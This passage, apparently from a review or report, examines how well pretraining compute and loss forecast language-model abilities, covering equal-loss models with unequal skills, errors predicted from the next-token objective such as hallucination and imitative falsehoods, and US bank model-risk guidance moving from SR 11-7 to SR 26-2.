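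This method comes later in development than the others because the base model must already exist. It ranks models without predicting their scores, so a developer can use it to choose between models but not to find out whether the chosen one will exceed some level of risk. It also only works if a stronger model has already done the task.

### Forecasts that include post-training

The scores users see depend on post-training, which can change while pretraining compute stays the same. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for thousands of models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of post-trained models exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this score using models from one period, then tested the curve on models from the next.

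The limit was stable on four of the benchmarks, where the share of newer models above it stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 2 percent. But newer models kept exceeding the limit on difficult mathematics problems. Base models also scored far below the limit on these problems, whereas they were already close to it on a benchmark that depends mainly on knowledge.

A forecast from pretraining compute can therefore remain accurate for knowledge tests but become outdated for mathematics tests. Zhang and colleagues estimated a limit of 54 percent on the mathematics problems for a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, but that estimate reflects the post-training methods in use when they collected their data.

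### What the forecasters had to supply

The table lists what researchers needed for each of the main forecasts, in addition to the training objective.

| Forecast | Models used | Test material used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval | Small models with up to 1/1,000 of the compute | Programming problems with automatic tests |
| Llama 3 on ARC Challenge | Small models with up to 1/3,800 of the compute, and Llama 2 | Questions with correct answers |
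| Thresholds from fine-tuning | Weaker models with about 1/2 to 1/4 of the compute | Training examples and test questions |
| Delphi on GSM8K, with hints | Small models with up to 1/1,000 of the compute, and a teacher | Problems with worked solutions |
| Base models as coding agents | The base models themselves, and stronger agents | Records of successful work, and automatic tests |

These forecasts depend on tests, which the loss formula does not provide. Someone first had to decide that programming or school mathematics mattered and write problems with known answers, so these methods cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

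A developer is much better placed than an outside reviewer to forecast a large model's scores, because it has the small models and knows how much compute the large one will use. A reviewer can ask the developer for the small models' scores, the forecast made from them, and the errors of earlier forecasts on the same benchmark.

Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found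 that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks.

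## Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

Many of these forecasts use compute to predict loss, then use loss to predict a test score. The second step works only if models with the same loss do about equally well on the test. Researchers have found models with the same loss but noticeably different test scores, even among models trained with the same objective on the same data.

### Equal losses on artificial languages

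Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text, so two models with equal losses may be making different mistakes. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) ruled this out by generating their own training text. Some of it came from random grammars and some from an existing language model, so they could calculate the true probability of every token, and hence the entropy, which is the lowest possible loss. They trained models until the loss almost reached the entropy. The models predicted a hidden token from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token, but the loss formula was otherwise the same.

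The researchers then tested what else the models had learned. In the main tests, they kept each model's parameters fixed and trained a probe on its internal activity, for example to identify a grammatical category in the sentence.

They found three ways to get equal losses and unequal scores. First, accuracy kept rising when they continued training after the loss had levelled off. Second, larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data and 2.0 on the text from the language model. Third, they trained one model with an extra objective designed to worsen its performance on later tasks while keeping its loss low. The table shows results for the grammar data, where the entropy was 3.196 nats.

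| What the probe read | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained model | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Model with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| The true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

For the last row, the researchers gave the probe the true probabilities of the hidden tokens instead of a model's internal activity. A perfect predictor could store these probabilities in a look-up table and achieve the lowest possible loss, but the probe learned least from them. The normally trained model had built up useful information while computing its predictions.

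Suppose two networks learn to predict a hidden bracket in strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. One counts the visible brackets, while the other combines a large number of random features until they give the right answer. Both predict perfectly, but only the first has learned something it can reuse to count the surplus of one bracket in an unbalanced string.

Liu and colleagues linked the difference to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They proved that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training moves the parameters towards flatter solutions even after the loss has stopped falling, because the examples in each batch are chosen at random. They also proved that the flattest perfect solution in the bracket example transfers.

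Two models that give the same probabilities to every token write the same text, so these differences matter mainly when a developer trains the models further or gives them unfamiliar input. The experiments used artificial text and models with at most 730 million parameters.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models many times, changing only the random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

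One task was addition. The researchers trained 200 models at each size on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. To make long sums easier, the models wrote each answer backwards, with markers showing which digits lined up. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The researchers still found two groups when they scored each sum by the loss on its worst token, a measure with no pass mark.

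No model with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer succeeded. Among larger models, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Suppose 20 percent of runs succeed at one size and 80 percent at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64 percent chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a sharp threshold. The developer also has a 4 percent chance of seeing the reverse.

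For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with random values. They then trained it on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds per mixture. When questions made up 5 percent of the data, most runs scored near zero because they did not give a valid answer option. At 10 percent, some runs still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored at about the level of guessing or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently when questions made up only 10 percent of the data. Much of the split in scores therefore reflects whether a run learned the answer format rather than its knowledge of the subjects.

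The two groups also appeared in the models' losses on the MMLU answers, but the distribution of their training losses across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

A third task shows most clearly why the training loss may not reflect the difference. The models learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In every training question, moving the first auxiliary gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The results differ for a sentence such as "The dog that doesn't bark does bite". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?", but moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the dog that bark does bite?"

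A model can use either rule and get about 100 percent on questions like those in training. The data also included sentences that the models only had to copy, and these could favour one rule. When 90 percent of them favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100 percent on sentences for which the two rules give different answers, and some scored zero. Three-layer models did not split this way and scored around 70 percent.

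### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues found the same dependence on luck in ordinary pretraining. They compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models still couldn't complete a repeated sequence when training ended at 143,000 steps. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do it, but at very different points in training.

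Another test used a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something away and the model has to identify Mary as the recipient. Many models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) never learned to do this.

To complete a repeated sequence, one attention head can attend to the previous token while another locates the matching place in the first copy. The researchers copied attention patterns into an earlier saved model, first trying each head in turn, then replacing the patterns of the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the correct token. They changed nothing else, and the earlier model gained most of the ability. It could therefore already use the right tokens, but its heads did not yet attend to them.

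An artificial task suggests why the search is so abrupt. The model reads 16 random bits and then predicts 16 more. Each output depends on whether three particular earlier bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, just as partial progress didn't help on the star graph. The loss stayed level for long periods and then fell in steps as attention heads learned to attend to the right bits for one output after another. When each output depended on eight bits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When its attention was biased towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000.

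The main Pythia experiments used one prompt per task, because a model could learn to answer different prompts for the same task at different times.

### When loss does predict performance

Across a wide range of ordinary models, loss is a better guide than these cases suggest. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved models. For each one, they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The two losses followed the curve

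L_test ≈ K × (L_general − E_general)^κ + E_test

where the E values are the lowest losses that models trained on a particular text collection can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the training text moved it a long way. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could process, the learning rate or the other common training settings made almost no difference, and a new vocabulary usually made only a small one. Even replacing Llama, which is built like the GPT models, with the very different Mamba design hardly moved the curve.

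The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion training tokens. The last two columns give the average loss on the answers to five benchmarks.

| Training text | Loss on that collection, both designs | Benchmark loss, Mamba | Benchmark loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
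| C4, general web pages | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The two designs have similar benchmark losses in every row. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 also had the same average loss, 3.58, over five collections of general text, but their benchmark losses differ by 0.74, mostly because of MMLU. Equal loss is much weaker evidence of equal ability when the training data differ, as the effect of Python text on Codex would suggest.

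Lourie and colleagues, in their work on small-scale experiments, call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). They say that if the data are the same, models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those are. They rely on this assumption so that researchers can compare designs by their losses with little compute. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes began to beat chance at the same loss, which also supports the assumption.

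*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that all seven models trained on altered versions of the text had better average accuracy than the baseline, and concludes that lower loss improves results overall. But the models' ranking by loss differed slightly from their ranking by accuracy.

### Average performance and particular skills

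Much of the disagreement comes from conflating average loss with whether a particular model has learned a particular skill. Suppose a benchmark draws on 100 skills, and each training run has an even chance of learning each one, independently of the rest. About 95 percent of runs will learn between 40 and 60 skills, so their averages will be similar. But two runs will typically differ on about 50 skills.

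Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured averages. Mamba never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet their curve described its loss there as well as it did on other benchmarks. A model's loss can therefore follow the curve closely on a test the model cannot do. Zhao and Baherwani tested single skills, mostly in small models that were barely large enough to learn them. Larger models succeeded more reliably, so differences between seeds should matter less when a model is easily large enough to learn a skill.

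*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on the same 125 billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts kept lowering the training loss, and it also lowered the loss on answers to HellaSwag and to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the loss fell at first and then rose, and accuracy could also get worse. Neither later reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the effect.

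Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would probably have missed this, because their nine benchmarks included no multi-step mathematics and they did not vary the number of experts. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a smaller mismatch between loss and ability in two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower loss than the one with 256 narrow layers, but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

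A new training method can also produce models with equal loss but different abilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Nexus* that training text comes from many sources. A model can reach a low average loss with parameters that are close to the best for every source, or with a compromise that is far from the best for each one. Their method favours parameter changes that reduce the loss on several sources at once.

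They trained two 3-billion-parameter models with next-token prediction on the same data, one by the standard method and one by theirs. The standard model had a loss of 1.606 and the new one 1.602. On GSM8K, the standard model scored 44 percent and the new one 59 percent. On a harder set of mathematics problems, they scored 32 and 40 percent. The new model did worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 29.6 percent against 32.8. With 1-billion-parameter models, the losses were identical and the GSM8K scores differed by only 2 points. The main results don't include a range across random seeds, so luck may account for part of the 15-point gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tested only widely used training settings, and they acknowledged that a new method might behave differently.

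For conventional models trained on the same text, loss predicts average performance well, especially on tests of knowledge. It is less reliable for multi-step reasoning, and it cannot establish that a model has a particular skill.

### Different objectives with similar results

Models can also learn much the same things from different objectives. Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained five versions of BERT, an early Google language model, on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. Some objectives had no obvious connection with language. In one, the model had to add up the numerical codes of a hidden word's characters, divide by five and give the remainder. In another, it had to predict a randomly assigned label for each hidden word.

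The researchers then used probes to test for linguistic knowledge, such as a sentence's tense and whether its subject was singular or plural. They also trained each model further on GLUE, a collection of language tests. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average GLUE score.

| Objective | Tense | Number of subject | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the hidden word | 88.5 | 87.4 | 79.8 |
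| Detect shuffled or replaced words | 87.8 | 88.7 | 79.8 |
| Predict the hidden word's first character | 86.0 | 88.9 | 76.7 |
| Predict the remainder from its character codes | 88.7 | 89.1 | 75.2 |
| Predict a random label | 72.1 | 74.3 | 56.4 |

Surprisingly, the model trained to predict remainders learned about tense, probably because working out the missing word helps predict the remainder, and grammar helps work out the word. Knowing the word doesn't help predict a random label, and the model trained on random labels did much worse. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the data and the model's size may matter more than the objective. Their results fit that view as long as knowledge of the text helps the model lower its loss. The lower GLUE scores of the character-based models also show that models with similar probe results can perform differently after further training.

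### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

A model with lower pretraining loss can perform worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after the researchers fine-tuned the copies to follow instructions, the one trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3 percent worse on several tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and only about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

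The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. To find the cause, they trained much smaller models on different amounts of text and added the same amount of random noise to their parameters. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Up to a point, the gain from extra pretraining outweighs this damage, but after that the damage grows faster than the gain. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and it produced the same pattern. The researchers found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect depends on the model as well as the amount of text.

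Later work connects the problem to the flatness that Liu and colleagues studied. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), models become more sensitive when developers reduce the learning rate, the size of each training step, towards the end of pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that using a method that seeks flatter solutions or a higher peak learning rate reduces the damage from fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, and finds that the value that gives the lowest pretraining loss does not always give the lowest loss after fine-tuning.

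Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that settings like these had almost no effect, but they tested models before any fine-tuning. Two base models on the same curve could still respond differently to the same post-training.

### What to ask for besides the objective and the loss

A reviewer who has the loss formula and the final loss still needs to know what text the model was trained on, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the training data had the largest effect on how loss relates to performance. For reasoning tasks, the reviewer also needs to know how much of the model is active for each token. If the developer plans further training, the number of pretraining tokens, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule matter too.

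Test results should come from the exact model that people will use, after all its post-training. Repeating a training run with a new seed will probably give almost the same loss, but a skill near the limit of the model's ability may appear or disappear. Developers can estimate that risk by training several copies, although this is usually too expensive for large models and a few copies give only a rough estimate. Even if all ten of ten copies succeed, as they did for the larger Pythia models at completing a repeated sequence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four.

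## Errors correctly deduced from the training objective

Several research groups each predicted a specific kind of error from the next-token objective, then tested models and found it. However, people could not use the objective to predict when models would learn arithmetic or how persuasive they would be.

### Improbable answers to simple puzzles

Rot-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can decode a message, whether or not it makes sense. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer was unlikely text.

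Their argument treats the model as looking for the most probable output given its input. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The probability of a candidate answer depends on two factors multiplied together, how well the answer fits the coded message and how common it is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A trained network estimates the first factor only roughly, so several answers remain possible, and the second factor favours the most common one.

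In one decoding test, the correct answer ended with "a bridge of their owl". Suppose a model has learned the cipher well enough to make the coded word 100 times more probable if the original was "owl" than if it was "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more probable than "owl" at the end of that sentence, the model will give "own" ten times the probability of "owl". GPT-4 wrote "own". When the researchers put one odd word in each of their ordinary sentences, GPT-4 replaced that word with the expected one more often than it decoded it correctly.

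The main tests started with 100 sentences from a news site. Replacing some words with unlikely ones made the sentences less probable, and then shuffling the words produced the least probable versions. The acronym tests used a different set of words. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97 | 53 |
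| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Form an acronym from first letters | 76 | 67 |

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common on the web than on equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 percent on ascending order and 80 percent on descending. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words only 3 percent of the time.

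Ciphers are useful here because a shift's frequency has little to do with its difficulty, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of one letter and 76 percent with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2 percent with a shift of two. The three easiest shifts were the ones predicted, but not in the predicted order. Rot-13, a shift of thirteen, is by far the most common in a large sample of web text, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two.

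*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the 2024 journal version by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a significant effect on accuracy in all but two combinations of model and task. In one of those, Gemini decoded no ciphers, so its accuracy could not fall any further. The researchers accept that other objectives might produce the same effects, since any system that models the probabilities of text would probably favour familiar sentences.

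### The same puzzles with reasoning models

Asking GPT-4 to work step by step improved its decoding, but it still did better on common shifts and probable sentences. o1 was a harder test of the prediction because OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview decoded 92 percent of the most probable sentences and 47 percent of the least probable.

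The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks almost closed. The model formed 99.9 percent of second-letter acronyms correctly, compared with 100 percent of first-letter ones. But a gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". The model also used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar tendency in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. It decoded a message correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly cast doubt on the answer because it "does not make sense in English". This is a single example, and newer models may do better. The follow-ups suggest that reinforcement learning reduces these errors without removing the preference for probable text.

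### Facts that appear once in the training text

Models also state invented facts, an error usually called hallucination. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model can make such errors because it predicts text well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know".

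Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work them out from a name. Suppose the training text contains 100 million true statements of people's birthdays, and 20 percent of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once.

1. **Estimate what is missing.** Draw one more statement from the same source. It is as likely as any of the others to be about someone who appears only once in the enlarged collection. About 20 percent of the statements fit that description, so there is about a 20 percent chance that the new one is about someone the training text never mentioned. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.
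2. **Find the best prediction for those people.** If the model gives the true date a probability of zero, its loss is infinite. With no information about the date, it does best by giving each of the 365 days an equal probability, for a loss of ln 365, or 5.90 nats.
3. **Generate an answer.** A date drawn from those probabilities is wrong 364 times out of 365. Even if the model gets every other birthday right, its overall error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent.

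The model may correctly recall birthdays that appeared only once in its training data. Their number matters because it indicates how many birthdays never appeared. Picking the most probable date would not prevent errors on the missing birthdays, because for an unknown person that date is as likely to be wrong as any other.

The formal result covers any way of training on N statements. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate is at least

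f − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where f is the share of statements about people who appear once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (here 364), and δ measures poor calibration. With N at 100 million and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is 18.0 percent. With a million statements it is only 7.7 percent, because the estimate of what is missing is less certain.

For the answers that the model gives a probability above 1/m, δ is the difference between the model's total probability for them and their actual share of the training text. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those answers by a factor slightly above or below 1, then rescaling so that everything adds up to one, changes the loss at a rate equal to the model's total minus the true share. If the two differ, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss, so training should remove most of the difference.

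### What the proof assumes and how "I don't know" escapes it

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask about the same mix of facts as the text covers. These assumptions make the task easier than it is in practice, so Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors. The proof also assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to each other. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model could often guess someone's native language from their name, so the bound would be too high for native languages. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker form of this assumption in Kalai and Vempala's work, which allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, up to a fixed factor.

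A model that outputs "I don't know" for every unfamiliar person makes no false statements. The bound does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated. In the example, the training text always gives a date, so the model would put all its probability on a reply that never appears there and none on the true date. Next-token training penalises this heavily, but post-training can reward it, so Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a calculator and a database of answers could output "I don't know" for everything else and never hallucinate.

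Yet post-trained models still invent facts. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing after pretraining because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would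 lose three points on average.

This part of the argument is less secure than the proof. Guessing is the best strategy under the scoring rule, but not all developers train directly on benchmark scores, and developers can reward caution in post-training.

### Common misconceptions

Next-token training also rewards a model for repeating mistakes that people often write down. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these imitative falsehoods and distinguishes them from mistakes a model makes because it has learned too little. GPT-3 made the second kind of mistake when it answered 14812 instead of 152643 for 1241 × 123. A larger model should do better on that question because its training text favours the right answer. But when many people write the same wrong answer to a question, a larger model may do worse because it imitates them more accurately.

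Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. The most truthful version of GPT-3 gave true answers to 58 percent, compared with 94 percent for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you can't see anything in it, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

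The test counts "no comment" as truthful, so small models could score well by saying little. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where saying little would not help. Larger models did better on questions with the same wording but no common misconception, which suggests that the wording did not cause their lower scores.

The scores are harder to interpret because the researchers tried many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model first and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which lowered its score. They did not do this with the other model families, so the lower scores of the larger models in those families are better evidence for the prediction.

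Lin and colleagues suggested training on objectives other than imitating web text. Models released soon afterwards, including OpenAI's post-trained InstructGPT, did better but remained far below the human score. Kalai and colleagues also report that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A larger post-trained model is therefore not necessarily less truthful than a smaller one.

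### Prompts that contain bugs

In public repositories, code with one mistake is likely to contain others, so a model that predicts such code well should continue a faulty program with more faults. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that Codex did write worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, tested this with partly written solutions to HumanEval problems. They changed an operator in each solution, such as a plus to a minus, and asked models to finish the program. One such change cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, an open model, by more than half. Attempts to correct for the bugs afterwards recovered only part of the loss.

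That drop does not prove imitation, because a faulty beginning also makes the problem harder. The model has to detect the fault and work around it. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) studies real code with a history of bugs and gives a further reason to expect copying. Training text often includes both the faulty version and the later correction, and a model may learn the faulty one. In that study, post-processing the models' output made it more consistent but did not significantly reduce the rate of wrong completions.

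Reinforcement learning can work against this tendency when the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, because a model then loses points for continuing a bug. Claude Opus 4.6 and later models can find and repair flaws in large projects, so they do more than extend the code they are given. But finding a bug on request differs from noticing one while writing something else, so a reviewer would need to test both.

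### Why errors were easier to predict than abilities

A training objective determines which outputs score well on average, but not which internal method a model will learn to produce them. Most of these predictions depended only on which outputs score well. For example, a model that matches web text closely will repeat its superstitions about mirrors, whatever method it uses. By contrast, predicting when GPT-3 would learn three-digit addition would have required knowing which method training would find and how large a model that method needed.

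*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction, borrowed from cognitive science. It classifies McCoy and colleagues' work as analysis at the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves. Other levels cover how the system solves it.

The predictions about errors were also more modest. McCoy and colleagues say only that some tasks are harder than others for a model, never that a model can't do them. People could have made equally modest predictions about some abilities. McCoy and colleagues note that a model practises summarising when it predicts what follows "In summary", and arithmetic when it predicts what follows "17 + 34 =".

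If the explanation is right, useful traits that depend only on averages should be as predictable as errors. Calibration is one such trait. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are right, which helps a user decide how much to trust them. Kalai and colleagues derive a basic form of calibration from the loss, and they reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Calibration and the invented birthdays both follow from the same argument, so whether a trait can be predicted from the training objective does not depend on whether it is an error or an ability.

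Errors that depend on the model's method should be harder to predict, and several were. Claude 3 decoded some rare ciphers well, although it also began with next-token training. McCoy and colleagues think it had learned a more general way of decoding. Bender and Koller were wrong about simple sums because they assumed that training on text could not produce a suitable method. GPT-4 reversed the earlier decline in performance on the hindsight neglect task.

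Bachmann and Nagarajan predicted the failure on star-shaped graphs by working out the copying trick that the model would learn in training. They could do this because every puzzle had the same simple structure. A reviewer may be able to do the same for a model trained on one narrow task, but web text contains too many kinds of problem for anyone to work out all the shortcuts this way.

A reviewer can use the objective to choose tests even without knowing the method a model uses. McCoy and colleagues point out that someone checking a model's decoding would normally encrypt a sample of ordinary sentences. Few of these would be improbable, so GPT-4 would have scored close to 51 percent, and the tester would have had no reason to suspect that its score could fall to 13 percent on improbable sentences.

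## Validating a language model in a bank

A bank's validators usually first see a language model after training, when a vendor offers it to one of the bank's departments. They have to decide whether the bank may use it for a particular job, often without access to its parameters or a full list of its training text. US regulators rewrote their guidance on model reviews in 2026 and left language models out of it.

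### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For fifteen years US banks used SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies named three core parts of validation: a review of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

In the conceptual soundness review, validators judged how well a model was designed and built, and checked the documents and evidence behind its methods and variables. They also had to check that the developers' judgement was well informed and agreed with published research and sound industry practice. A validator can examine a credit scorecard closely this way, by asking why the developers chose past arrears as a variable, what the bank's own loans show about it, and whether other lenders have found the same.

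The same questions do little to distinguish one language model from another. Nobody selects a language model's variables one by one, and next-token training is standard practice with a large literature behind it. The smallest GPT-3 model, which could hardly add, and Mythos Preview, which writes exploits, would therefore both pass.

A bank might also have doubted that SR 11-7 applied, because the agencies defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a bank that uses a language model to write letters never looks at the model's probabilities. But the agencies added that qualitative tools outside the definition should also go through a rigorous control process.

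On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The conceptual soundness review now explicitly includes the selection of data. The agencies also accept that evaluating a model's theory may not always be the most practical approach, and offer two alternatives. One is interpretability measures, which show what inside a model or its inputs led to an output. The other is benchmarking, which here means comparing a model with other models rather than scoring it on a fixed set of problems.

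The new guidance is looser in other ways. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing depend on the model. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect each bank to choose controls for these systems through its own risk management. The passage on interpretability therefore applies to a neural network that flags suspicious card payments but not to one that writes to cardholders, even though interpretability measures and comparisons with other models would suit language models well.

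### What regulators have published since

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In June, the Daily Record (2026) reported that the request was still planned and would impose no new rules. The request does not appear to have come out by early December.

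Commentators disagreed about how much the omission mattered. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) read the omission as a sign that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argued that banks still had to address its risks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* raised more concerns, because bankers would have to settle many of those questions themselves. It cited large gaps in standard insurance cover and a count in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025.

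The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the name is not evidence of a system's capability. It advises examiners to judge a system by the possible consequences of its failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people watch it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

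According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no requirements for banks. Some principles of model risk management may still be useful for generative AI, but banks may have to adapt them to systems that change often, depend on outside suppliers and can give different answers to the same question.

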